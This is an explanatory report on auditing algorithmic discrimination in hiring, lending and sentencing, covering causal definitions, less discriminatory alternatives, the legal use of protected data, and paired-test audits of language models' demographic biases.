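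Drawing the arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that the two are separate. Calculating the arrow's effect also requires modularity, which means that an analyst can change one part of the diagram while the rest keeps working as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category does not meet this condition, because the expectations that steer women towards some subjects are part of what it means to be a woman in that society, not effects of being one. Similarly, moving diagonally is part of what makes a chess piece a bishop, so it would be odd to ask how the piece would move if only its being a bishop changed.

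If they are right, an analyst who draws the diagram has already taken a view on what sex is and which treatment of women is unfair. The calculation then just expresses that view as a number. They would prefer people to debate the view openly.

One reply is to study how decision-makers respond to *perceived* race or sex. Greiner and Rubin (2011) suggest treating the cause as beginning when a decision-maker first perceives the attribute. Everything before that moment, such as schooling, counts as background. Experimenters can vary the perception, as they do when they send employers CVs that differ only in the name. This answers the objection reasonably well for disparate treatment, although a name may also suggest class or age. It helps less with disparate impact, where the dispute is often about the background itself.

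Sen and Wasow (2016) instead treat race as a bundle of components, including skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change separately. A researcher can then run an experiment on how dialect affects hiring without asking what would happen if someone's entire race were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that experiment and still ask why discrimination by dialect should count as *racial* discrimination, which researchers cannot determine by experiment.

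Jung and colleagues avoid defining the effect of race, which they agree is difficult and perhaps impossible to do rigorously. In their model of *Griggs*, they need only a correlation between race and the diploma. In their police study, they compare groups at equal risk and make no claim about what would have happened to the same person if that person were of another race. This is the best approach for most audits of disparate impact, because a court has to determine whether a practice disadvantages a group and whether its purpose justifies the disadvantage, and it can do both without imagining a change in anyone's race.

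### Who chooses the permitted features

An auditor cannot determine from hiring records alone which features to hold equal. The licence and the biased rating produced the same table, so any formula that uses only the table must give the same result for both. Adding a causal diagram distinguishes the two examples because it shows that supervisors were biased. But if group B has fewer licences because training colleges once excluded its members, someone must still decide whether the employer may rely on the licence today, even with a diagram and an undisputed history.

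*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) traces such disagreements to political beliefs about why groups differ. People who attribute differences mainly to individuals' conduct will accept a model that uses the existing data and ignores race, while people who attribute them to social conditions will see the same model as "covert discrimination". This describes public debate well, but not the legal standard. A court can agree that unequal schooling caused a difference in test scores and still allow the test if the job requires what it measures.

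Legal principles also conflict. *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (Keswani and Celis, 2024) contrasts anti-classification, which aims to make decisions independent of protected attributes, with anti-subordination, which aims to dismantle social hierarchies even if that means using those attributes. Someone who favors anti-subordination will be reluctant to hold equal any feature that reflects past exclusion. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some scholars think judicial support for anti-subordination is waning.

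The legal position an auditor follows can change the disparity they measure, as Duke Power's diploma requirement shows. Under *Albemarle*, an auditor should not hold diplomas equal without evidence that the job requires one. The Office of Legal Counsel's presumption could allow the auditor to hold them equal from the start. The audit would then find no disparity at Duke Power, even though the disparity there gave rise to the disparate impact doctrine.

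Burdens of proof offer some guidance where the law is unsettled. In a disparate-impact audit, the auditor can first report the gap among people who meet the undisputed minimum requirements, then hold further features equal only if the employer has evidence to justify them. In a disparate-treatment audit, the auditor should hold equal the main factors the employer actually used, as *Bazemore* implies, and separately check whether discrimination affected any of them.

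Sargeant and Magnusson advise developers who find a remaining disparity to add further legitimate features to the model or, if necessary, not to use the model. Better information about applicants can reduce a disparity. But an employer that keeps adding features for the audit to hold equal will eventually eliminate the measured gap for almost any model, because most features carry some information about race or sex. The auditor should therefore list the permitted features, with the reason for each, before seeing how they change the result.

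## Less discriminatory alternatives and the use of protected data

An employer that has justified every feature in its model can still lose a disparate-impact case if another model would have worked as well for the employer with a smaller disparity. In American cases, the claimant has to produce that alternative, and claimants rarely had the data or money to find one. Predictive models make alternatives easier to find, but searching for them requires data on race or sex, which the model is not supposed to use.

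### Why equally accurate models differ

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. Both of these models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly approved, wrongly refused | 15, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Women wrongly approved, wrongly refused | 5, 15 | 10, 10 |
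| Men approved | 60 | 50 |
| Women approved | 40 | 50 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Different models can be equally accurate at the same task, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, and that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

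A very accurate model leaves fewer mistakes to redistribute. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate where the room runs out. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR,

where TPR is the share of good applicants it approves, FPR is the share of bad applicants it approves, and λ is the weight the firm gives to approving bad ones. If group 1 has the higher share of good applicants, some set of decisions with no disparity is at least as useful as the firm's model whenever the model's U is no higher than

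U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR is the share of good applicants in each group. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, and λ is 1, then U* is 0.8. Eliminating the disparity would not necessarily cost the lender anything unless the model did better than approving 90 per cent of good applicants and 10 per cent of bad ones.

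Laufer and colleagues conclude that firms can seldom defend a disparity by saying that accuracy makes it inevitable. However, their calculation requires knowing in advance who will repay. It shows that better decisions are possible, but a developer may lack the features needed to make them.

### How a search works

A developer trains many versions of a model, varying the features, the training sample or the technical settings, then measures each version's accuracy and disparity on data kept out of training. The developer plots accuracy against disparity and discards any version that another beats on both. Among the versions accurate enough for the business, the developer picks the one with the smallest disparity and checks it on a third set of data, because the best result among many versions may just be due to chance.

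The electrician employer might get these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| All seven features | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Without first name | 74.0% | 0.72 |
| Without employment gaps | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| Gaps replaced by date of last training course | 74.1% | 0.85 |
| Without the skills test | 69.0% | 0.90 |

Replacing employment gaps with the date of the last training course raises accuracy and reduces the disparity, so the employer has no good reason to keep the original model. Removing the skills test reduces the disparity further but lowers accuracy by five points. If the employer could not obtain the training dates, it would have to decide whether an extra 0.2 points of accuracy justifies keeping employment gaps.

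Developers can also change what a model predicts. Black and colleagues describe a study of American tax audits in which models had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated, a change that required no new data.

Firms may object that such a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but also that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search as a stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the effort, though someone still has to decide how much effort a given reduction is worth.

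### What the tests found

Laufer and colleagues tested a deliberately simple search on the census records that Datta and colleagues had used. They retrained each type of model on random resamples of the data, or with a different random starting point, and then picked the version with the smallest disparity out of 100. Compared with the average version, the chosen one performed as follows on new data:

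| Type of model | Change in disparity (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | How often the choice was really the best of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new starting point | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, became both fairer and more useful, though the disparity fell only slightly. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the disparity was already slight, the search did not significantly reduce it. The search chose the best of the 100 only about 1 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

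Black and colleagues suggest that a claimant could use a model that a firm rejected as evidence that the firm knew of a better alternative. But a firm that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to have had the smallest disparity, so a rejected model is good evidence only if the firm's own data showed the model's advantage at the time.

Gillis and colleagues search more systematically. Laufer and colleagues describe the method as an exact optimisation that looks for linear models with less disparity while limiting both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Such a method can also prove that no better linear model exists for a given dataset, but the proof does not cover other kinds of model or next year's applicants.

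A claimant who already has the firm's data can make an alternative look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and all new applicants. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. They therefore propose that an alternative should count only if people can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to be more suspicious of a complicated model than of a simple one.

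### The Upstart monitorship

At the online lender Upstart, the parties to a search for a less discriminatory alternative disagreed even after finding one. Upstart's model used data on borrowers' education, which two advocacy groups feared would disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. In December 2020 Upstart and the groups agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the model.

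Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) set an approval ratio of 0.90 as the threshold for seeking less discriminatory alternatives, and only Black applicants fell below it. Relman Colfax did not adjust the ratio for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, so removing individual proxies was not an obvious remedy.

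The monitor then tried different combinations of input features and technical settings, and found what it considered a viable alternative with less disparity. By then Upstart had updated its model. Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations for testing future versions, but the two could not agree on how accurate an alternative had to be.

The monitor reasoned that nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform, so an alternative should qualify if its expected performance falls within the likely range for the existing model. Upstart replied that this would unacceptably compromise accuracy and offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it. Relman Colfax warned in its final report of the same title (2024) that if alternatives must match the existing model's measured performance exactly, lenders may "rarely if ever" adopt them.

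A lender could reasonably object to the monitor's approach on statistical grounds. Suppose a model is right about 74 per cent of 10,000 borrowers, so the likely range for its accuracy is roughly 73.1 to 74.9 per cent. An alternative that scores 73.5 per cent falls within that range. But if the two models disagree about only 200 borrowers, and the original is right about 125 of them and the alternative about 75, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The alternative is slightly but reliably less accurate for borrowers like these. The monitor could answer that future borrowers will differ from past ones, which is why it stressed in its 2022 report that Upstart's metric did not capture all the uncertainty. Still, in a case like this it would be clearer to acknowledge that the alternative is half a percentage point less accurate and ask whether the lender should accept that loss.

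### How much a business must give up

American law has not settled how closely a less discriminatory alternative must match the original practice in performance and cost. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense could not justify a discriminatory practice. The federal housing department refused in 2013 to require that alternatives be "equally effective", because many housing practices are hard to measure. Employment courts have often used that phrase, and the Office of Legal Counsel insisted on it in its 2026 opinion. Black and colleagues infer from Congress's rejection of *Wards Cove* that an alternative may perform a little differently and cost something. Their reading is plausible, but Congress didn't specify how much difference in performance or added cost is acceptable.

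They also want courts to require a firm claiming business necessity to show that it reasonably searched for a less discriminatory alternative, instead of waiting for the claimant to find one. The firm has the data and already compares many models for accuracy, so comparing their disparities too would take little extra work. Whether a search is reasonable would depend on the firm's resources, industry practice and the size of the disparity.

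The main legal objection to a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives is that Title VII places alternatives in a separate step, where the claimant has the burden. Black and colleagues reply that some courts have considered alternatives at the earlier step too, and that under the Uniform Guidelines an employer should look for them when it validates a test. The Guidelines offer weaker support now that the EEOC plans to rescind them. The 2026 credit rule also leaves little basis for such a duty in federal credit regulation outside mortgage lending.

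### Four uses of protected data

A developer cannot measure a disparity between men and women without knowing, or estimating, who is a man and who is a woman. But the developer can use that information in four ways, which carry different legal risks in the United States:

| Use | Example in hiring | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| To test | Compare men's and women's selection rates | Low, because testing changes nobody's result |
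| To choose | Pick the model with the smaller disparity from several finished ones | Disputed |
| To train | Penalise the model during training for selecting men and women at different rates | Disputed, and higher if the model learns to treat them differently |
| To decide | Give women a lower pass mark | Title VII expressly forbids it |

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the same feature may predict an outcome differently in different groups, and that separate models for each group would correct for this. In American hiring, applying a separate model to each group would mean using protected data to make decisions.

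### *Ricci* and choosing a model for its results

The leading case, *Ricci*, concerned promotion exams that 118 firefighters took in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2003. The pass rates of Black and Hispanic candidates were about half those of white candidates, and no Black candidate scored high enough to be considered for the vacancies. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well then sued the city.

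The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, because the city lacked the "strong basis in evidence" of disparate-impact liability that it needed to act on race.

The ruling's discussion of how the exams were weighted is especially relevant to models. The written exam counted for 60 per cent of the score and the oral exam for 40. If the weights had been 30 and 70, the city could have considered Black candidates for the vacancies. The Court found no evidence that these weights would have been equally valid, and added that changing them after the exam to improve the racial results could have violated the ban on adjusting scores by race.

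A developer who retrains a model after seeing its disparities also changes its weights because of how its results differ by race or sex. If the lender in the earlier example replaces Model 1 with Model 2, it will refuse some men whom Model 1 would have approved. Those men can argue that they would have received loans but for the lender's attention to sex.

The law professor Pauline Kim, who co-wrote the paper by Black and colleagues, has given the fullest reply. She argues that a developer who compares finished models does not base any decision about an individual on race, and that the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim adds that nobody is entitled to the results of a particular model, so correcting its flaws does not give preference to the people it harmed. New Haven's firefighters had spent months preparing for an exam the city had announced,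 whereas applicants have no comparable stake in a model the employer never used. The Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity.

In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Alice Xiang warns that courts' preference for ignoring protected attributes could make biased algorithms lawful and attempts to correct them unlawful. Xiang proposes relying more on causal evidence. Under this approach, an employer has better grounds for correcting a disparity if it can show that ratings from biased supervisors caused it than if it simply wants equal numbers.

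Kim's reply is strongest for a model that nobody has used yet. It is weaker for one that the developer retrains every month, because each update follows a set of real decisions. But a careful search for alternatives can provide the evidence that New Haven lacked. An employer that finds an equally accurate model with much less disparity has good reason to think that a claimant could find it too, and that keeping the old model would therefore be unlawful.

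Black and colleagues add that *SFFA* concerned the use of race to decide between individual applicants, and that the Constitution's equal-protection clause does not directly bind private companies. But the political risk has grown since they wrote. The 2026 credit rule covers neutral criteria intended to *advantage* a group, and the Supreme Court may reveal its view of neutral rules that officials choose with race in mind when it decides its pending case on Maryland's middle schools. An employer would be safer adopting a general rule in advance, such as choosing the model with the smallest disparity among equally accurate ones, whichever group benefits.

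### Models that work out the attribute for themselves

Penalising disparities during training can have an unintended effect. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognise features of face photographs, such as whether the person was smiling. They penalised the networks for giving positive answers at different rates to different groups, such as men and women. The networks were not given the protected attribute as an input. The researchers then tested how easily a simple second model could recover that attribute from the network's last internal layer.

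They tried 72 combinations of target and protected attribute, each with 12 penalty strengths. The networks became fairer by making more use of the protected attribute. In 71 combinations, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In one case the second model could identify sex with 98 per cent accuracy.

To show what such a network does with the information, Lohaus and colleagues built one that used it openly. It calculates a score f(x) for the target and a guess g(x) at the person's sex, close to 1 for men and 0 for women, and combines them:

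F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

The answer is positive if F(x) is above zero. f(x) must therefore exceed −a₂ for someone the network classifies as a woman, and −a₂ − a₁ for someone it classifies as a man. If a₂ is 0 and a₁ is −0.3, the thresholds are 0 for women and 0.3 for men. On some tasks, this explicitly sex-based model closely reproduced the penalised networks' decisions. The researchers could also identify people who would have received a positive answer if they had looked like the other sex.

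An earlier proof by Lipton and colleagues explains this result. It showed that the most accurate way to keep a disparity below a given limit is to use a separate threshold for each group. A network trained to be accurate while keeping the disparity small will therefore tend to approximate separate thresholds if its inputs reveal the groups. In hiring, that could amount to the different pass marks that Title VII forbids.

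Photographs reveal sex far more clearly than most job applications do, so the effect may be weaker in a model with seven ordinary features. The finding also does not apply when a developer trains models in the usual way and then chooses between them, as Laufer and colleagues did, because nothing in that process trains any individual model to infer anyone's sex. Averaging the attribute out, as Pope and Sydnor proposed, also avoids separate thresholds. Developers who use a penalty should test whether the finished model has learned to treat groups differently.

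### Estimating race from names and addresses

An employer can ask applicants for their race and sex on a separate form. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so auditors estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname and where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / Σ P(r | surname) × P(area | r),

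where the sum runs over all races r. Suppose, with only two groups, that 40 per cent of people with a surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and that an applicant's area contains 0.3 per cent of the country's Black population and 0.1 per cent of its white population. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 67%.

Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of Black applicants and 80 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 20 per cent of the people the auditor labels Black are white, and 10 per cent of those labelled white are Black, the measured approval rates are 64 and 78 per cent, a ratio of 0.82. The lender then appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

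That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. But the method identifies Black applicants most easily in mostly Black areas, which are often poorer. If the lender approves a smaller share of these applicants than of other Black applicants, an audit that counts only the people the method identifies will exaggerate the disparity. A 2014 study by Charles River Associates for a lenders' trade association found that the method identified fewer than a quarter of Black mortgage borrowers with a cut-off of 80 per cent certainty. The association had an interest in criticising the method, but a strict cut-off does miss many people. Auditors can reduce the problem by using the probabilities as weights and checking the estimates on people whose race they know.

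Membership in some groups is too hard to estimate reliably. The Upstart monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants for this reason.

### European rules on sensitive data

Under European data-protection law, an auditor's estimate of someone's ethnicity is itself sensitive data. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that surnames and addresses also become sensitive data when an auditor uses them to make that estimate. The auditor therefore needs a legal basis for using sensitive data whether they estimate ethnicity or ask for it, and estimating may produce less accurate data.

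The EU's AI Act provides such a basis. The original Article 10(5) covered only *providers* of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers *deployers*, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a hiring tool can now rely on Article 4a to test the tool on its own applicants.

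The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, explains that a deployer's actions can also cause bias and that lower-risk systems can discriminate too. The EU's data-protection authorities had urged legislators to permit the wider use of protected data only where strictly necessary, National Law Review reports. According to Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*, Parliament reinstated that standard, and the final text includes it.

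Anyone who relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. They must also:

- limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes;
- restrict and record who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why they needed it.

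These conditions protect the people in the data but make some audits harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could prevent a company from handing sensitive data to an outside auditor such as the Upstart monitor. Deleting the data after a correction may also leave the company without evidence if someone later challenges the model.

Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data but doesn't require deployers, or anyone working on lower-risk systems, to look for bias. Another part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, though the 2026 amendments postponed that duty. The permission already applies so that these providers can prepare. It covers only special category data, which doesn't include sex or age, so a company can test for differences between men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules.

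EU equality law still determines whether a model corrected under Article 4a may treat two applicants differently because of their ethnicity. Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law is more permissive than American law toward measures that remedy indirect discrimination.

UK law distinguishes more explicitly between using protected data for testing and using it for decisions. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. The electrician employer could rely on that provision to compare its model's results by ethnicity, but not to give any applicant a different pass mark.

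## Language models that decide from free text

A large language model, a system trained to continue text and follow written instructions, can read a CV and answer "yes" or "no" without anyone first turning the CV into features. If the employer hiring electricians replaced its seven-input model with a language model, an auditor would have no list of inputs to approve or remove. The language model receives the whole document, including the applicant's name, hobbies and choice of words, and nobody can directly look up how much weight each one gets.

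Auditors use a paired test. They copy a document, change only a name, a pronoun or a stated attribute, and compare the model's decisions on the two versions. Economists test human employers in much the same way, by sending out matched fictional applications. With a model, an auditor can run thousands of pairs and see both decisions on the same vacancy.

### What a paired test measures

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to reply with one word on whether to call the candidate for a phone screen.

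The gap between the groups depends only on the pairs with different answers. If b is the number in which only the white candidate got a call, and c the number in which only the Black candidate did, the gap is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. Four of the models gave these results:

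| Model | Only the white candidate called | Only the Black candidate called | Gap (points) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.1 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 | 143 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini's answer changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, more than three times as many as Gemma's, but an audit that reported only the average gap would rank it as the fairest of the four. Title VII protects individuals, as the Supreme Court said in *Manhart*, so an employer could not defend rejecting one Black applicant by pointing to another who gained from the same model. Before concluding that the model responds to race, though, an auditor should check how often its answer changes between two names from the *same* group. If swapping one white name for another changes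 as many decisions, the model's answers vary erratically with names in general.

A paired test gives good evidence about disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact because it keeps the rest of the document the same. Suppose a model rejects every CV with an employment gap of more than a year and accepts all others. If 10 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have such a gap, the model accepts 90 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.78. Changing the name on a CV never changes the decision, so the model passes the paired test. To find the disparity, the auditor has to run the model on real applicants' CVs and compare the groups' acceptance rates.

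The test also doesn't show whether the model's reasons are related to the job. Two identical CVs get the same answer whether the model rewards skill or long words, so the employer still needs evidence that the model's choices predict good work. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) comes closer to providing this evidence by comparing language models with a purpose-built hiring model on accuracy as well as group disparities. It concludes that a well-designed model can do well on both. An employer that changes the model or its instructions has in effect adopted a new selection test, and the old validation may not apply.

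Auditors can recover part of the missing feature list by varying other facts in the document. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this for hiring, lending and university admissions. Their program uses one language model to read sample applications and suggest attributes that might matter. It then writes versions with and without each attribute and compares the tested model's decisions. With the finances unchanged, two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often than versions without that tone. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2 to 5 points.

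Formal tone seems to be a neutral but unjustified feature in lending, and English proficiency is often linked to national origin. Arcuschin and colleagues leave such judgements to the user. They describe each factor they detect as a candidate for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination.

### Legal and extralegal factors in sentencing

Criminal courts have a more explicit list of permitted reasons for their decisions than most employers do. Sentencing researchers have long separated legal factors, such as the offence and the defendant's record, from extralegal ones, such as sex and wealth. They have usually controlled for as many legal factors as they could and treated the remaining difference between groups as unwarranted.

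Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant explain why this can go wrong in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*. A guilty plea or the quantity of drugs is settled before the judge deliberates, but the judge assesses whether the defendant's remorse is genuine, and a prejudiced judge may see less remorse in some groups. Like academic rank in the pay cases, remorse may then be both a legitimate reason and a tainted variable. When Pina-Sánchez and colleagues tried different sets of controls on real cases, they found fairly consistent disparities against Black offenders in US federal courts, but the estimates for Hispanic offenders were inconclusive.

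With a language model, a researcher can avoid this dilemma by changing the defendant's sex in the case file before the model assesses anything. If the model treats a man's remorse as less credible than a woman's, the difference in their sentences includes that effect. The researcher still has to decide which attributes are extralegal.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built JudiFair, a large dataset for such tests, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It covers 65 labels, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's age and the judge's wealth, with 161 possible values in total. Rewriting each judgment for each value gives 177,100 versions of the case facts. The researchers told 16 models to act as a judge in Chinese law and sentence the defendant without explanation. They ran 15 of the models at a temperature of 0, the setting that minimises randomness.

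Depending on the model, changing a label changed the sentence in between 7.5 and 59 per cent of the judgments. To separate consistent shifts from noise, Hu and colleagues fitted an equation for each label,

ln(months + 1) = effect of the label + a constant for each judgment + error,

which compares versions of the same case. They tested 96 label values, so chance alone would produce about ten significant results at the 10 per cent level. The models had between 12 and 39, and for 14 of the 15 the number was too high to attribute to chance. This calculation treats the 96 results as independent, although they come from the same pool of judgments, so it may overstate the certainty.

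The individual effects were mostly modest, and models disagreed about their direction. For three of the models, the approximate changes in sentence were:

| Change in the case file | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | −3% | +6% | +11% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | +2% | −9% | −10% |
| Defendant is penniless, not a saver with a million | −5% | −11% | Not significant |
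| Judge is penniless, not a saver with a million | +7% | +6% | +6% |

An 11 per cent increase would add about four months to a three-year sentence. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reproduce the biases of human judges, such as leniency towards women, but two of these three models gave women longer sentences. The effect of the judge's wealth cannot come directly from the judgments either, which do not record it.

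The models were also poor at the task, and their sentences differed from the courts' sentences by an average of 65 months. That inaccuracy is a stronger reason to keep them out of court than any effect in the table. Most were small or medium-sized models that did not reason before answering. The more accurate models tended to show more bias, perhaps because they had learned more from real sentencing patterns.

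*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is more favourable to the models. In two fictional cases of rape and violence, the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude varied less than those of 123 retired judges. This consistency is valuable, but a perfectly consistent model could still add two months to every man's sentence.

In the smaller Polish experiment, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (2025), Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka wrote 600 artificial indictments, varying the defendant's name, sex and number of children, and gave them to two older models, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. LLaMA sentenced men to an average of 5.67 months and women to 5.53, while Mixtral sentenced men to 7.51 and women to 6.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. LLaMA's average sentence rose from 5.28 months for defendants with no children to 5.90 for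 those with five, but the correlation was weak (0.16). Mixtral showed no such trend.

The paper's abstract mentions significant disparities affecting women with children, which these results do not support. For LLaMA, the paper gives the same averages, correlation and p-values for the value of the stolen goods and the number of children, so one set is probably a copying error. The researchers discarded 75 responses as unusable. One of these, a fragment of code that gave women six months and everyone else eight, was the clearest sign of unequal treatment in the experiment.

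Struniawski and colleagues call the value of the stolen goods legally irrelevant in their abstract and legally relevant in their conclusion. The conclusion is right, since Article 53 of the Polish Criminal Code requires judges to consider the harm an offence caused. It also mentions the offender's personal circumstances, so even having children is hard to class as legally irrelevant. English sentencing guidelines let judges reduce a sentence for someone who is the main carer of dependants, whereas the US federal guidelines long treated family responsibilities as ordinarily irrelevant. A shorter sentence for a mother of three could therefore be correct in one country and an error in another, but LLaMA gave parents longer sentences, which would be hard to defend in any of these countries.

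Hu and colleagues dealt with this problem by leaving out crimes for which Chinese law makes an attribute relevant. When they tested the effect of a defendant's occupation, for example, they excluded bribery cases, because holding public office can be part of the offence.

Sexual orientation is less often relevant to sentencing. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (2026) analyses 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, covering several offences and jurisdictions. Heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Adding general legal principles to the instructions reduced but did not remove the difference. No model's explanation mentioned sexual orientation.

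The difference appeared mostly in scenarios where the context made sexual orientation salient, which makes it harder to interpret. Suppose a gay man hits someone who has been shouting anti-gay abuse at him. Changing the man's orientation to heterosexual also changes how provoking the abuse was, and provocation is a legal factor. A paired test isolates an extralegal attribute only if changing that attribute doesn't alter the legal significance of the other facts.

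### Preferences for women and minority candidates

Many recent hiring experiments have found that language models favour the groups that discrimination law was mainly written to protect. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male candidates. Every later model either favoured Black candidates or showed no significant racial gap, and most favoured women. The largest gap was in Claude 3 Haiku, which called about 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men with identical CVs, a male-to-female ratio of 0.79. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023.

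Arcuschin and colleagues looked for factors that shifted models' decisions but that the models' reasoning rarely cited. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 such effects of gender favoured women, and all 21 such effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most were between 2 and 6 percentage points. These preferences are also a problem under Title VII, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Ames*.

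*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of over 360,000 randomised CVs in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. These effects could cancel out in an audit that compared Black and white applicants without separating men from women. The paper also describes a test in which software that retrieves CVs by similarity to a job advertisement favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 18 models favoured CVs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men over those associated with Malay and Indian women. The CVs were anonymised, but the models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed and sex from hobbies.

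Researchers reach different conclusions partly because they ask different questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than men and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to an otherwise identical man. An audit that tested only hiring would have found a bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

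In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped the second time. When the choice brought a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. When it brought a harm, such as dismissal or eviction, they chose the man 51.3 per cent of the time. Deleting the field that stated each person's sex lowered the 56.4 per cent figure only to 54.1 per cent, probably because the names remained.

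The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their sex, since the models chose whoever was listed first 57.2 per cent of the time. An employer that lists applicants alphabetically could therefore disadvantage an ethnic group whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet, even if its model does not use ethnicity.

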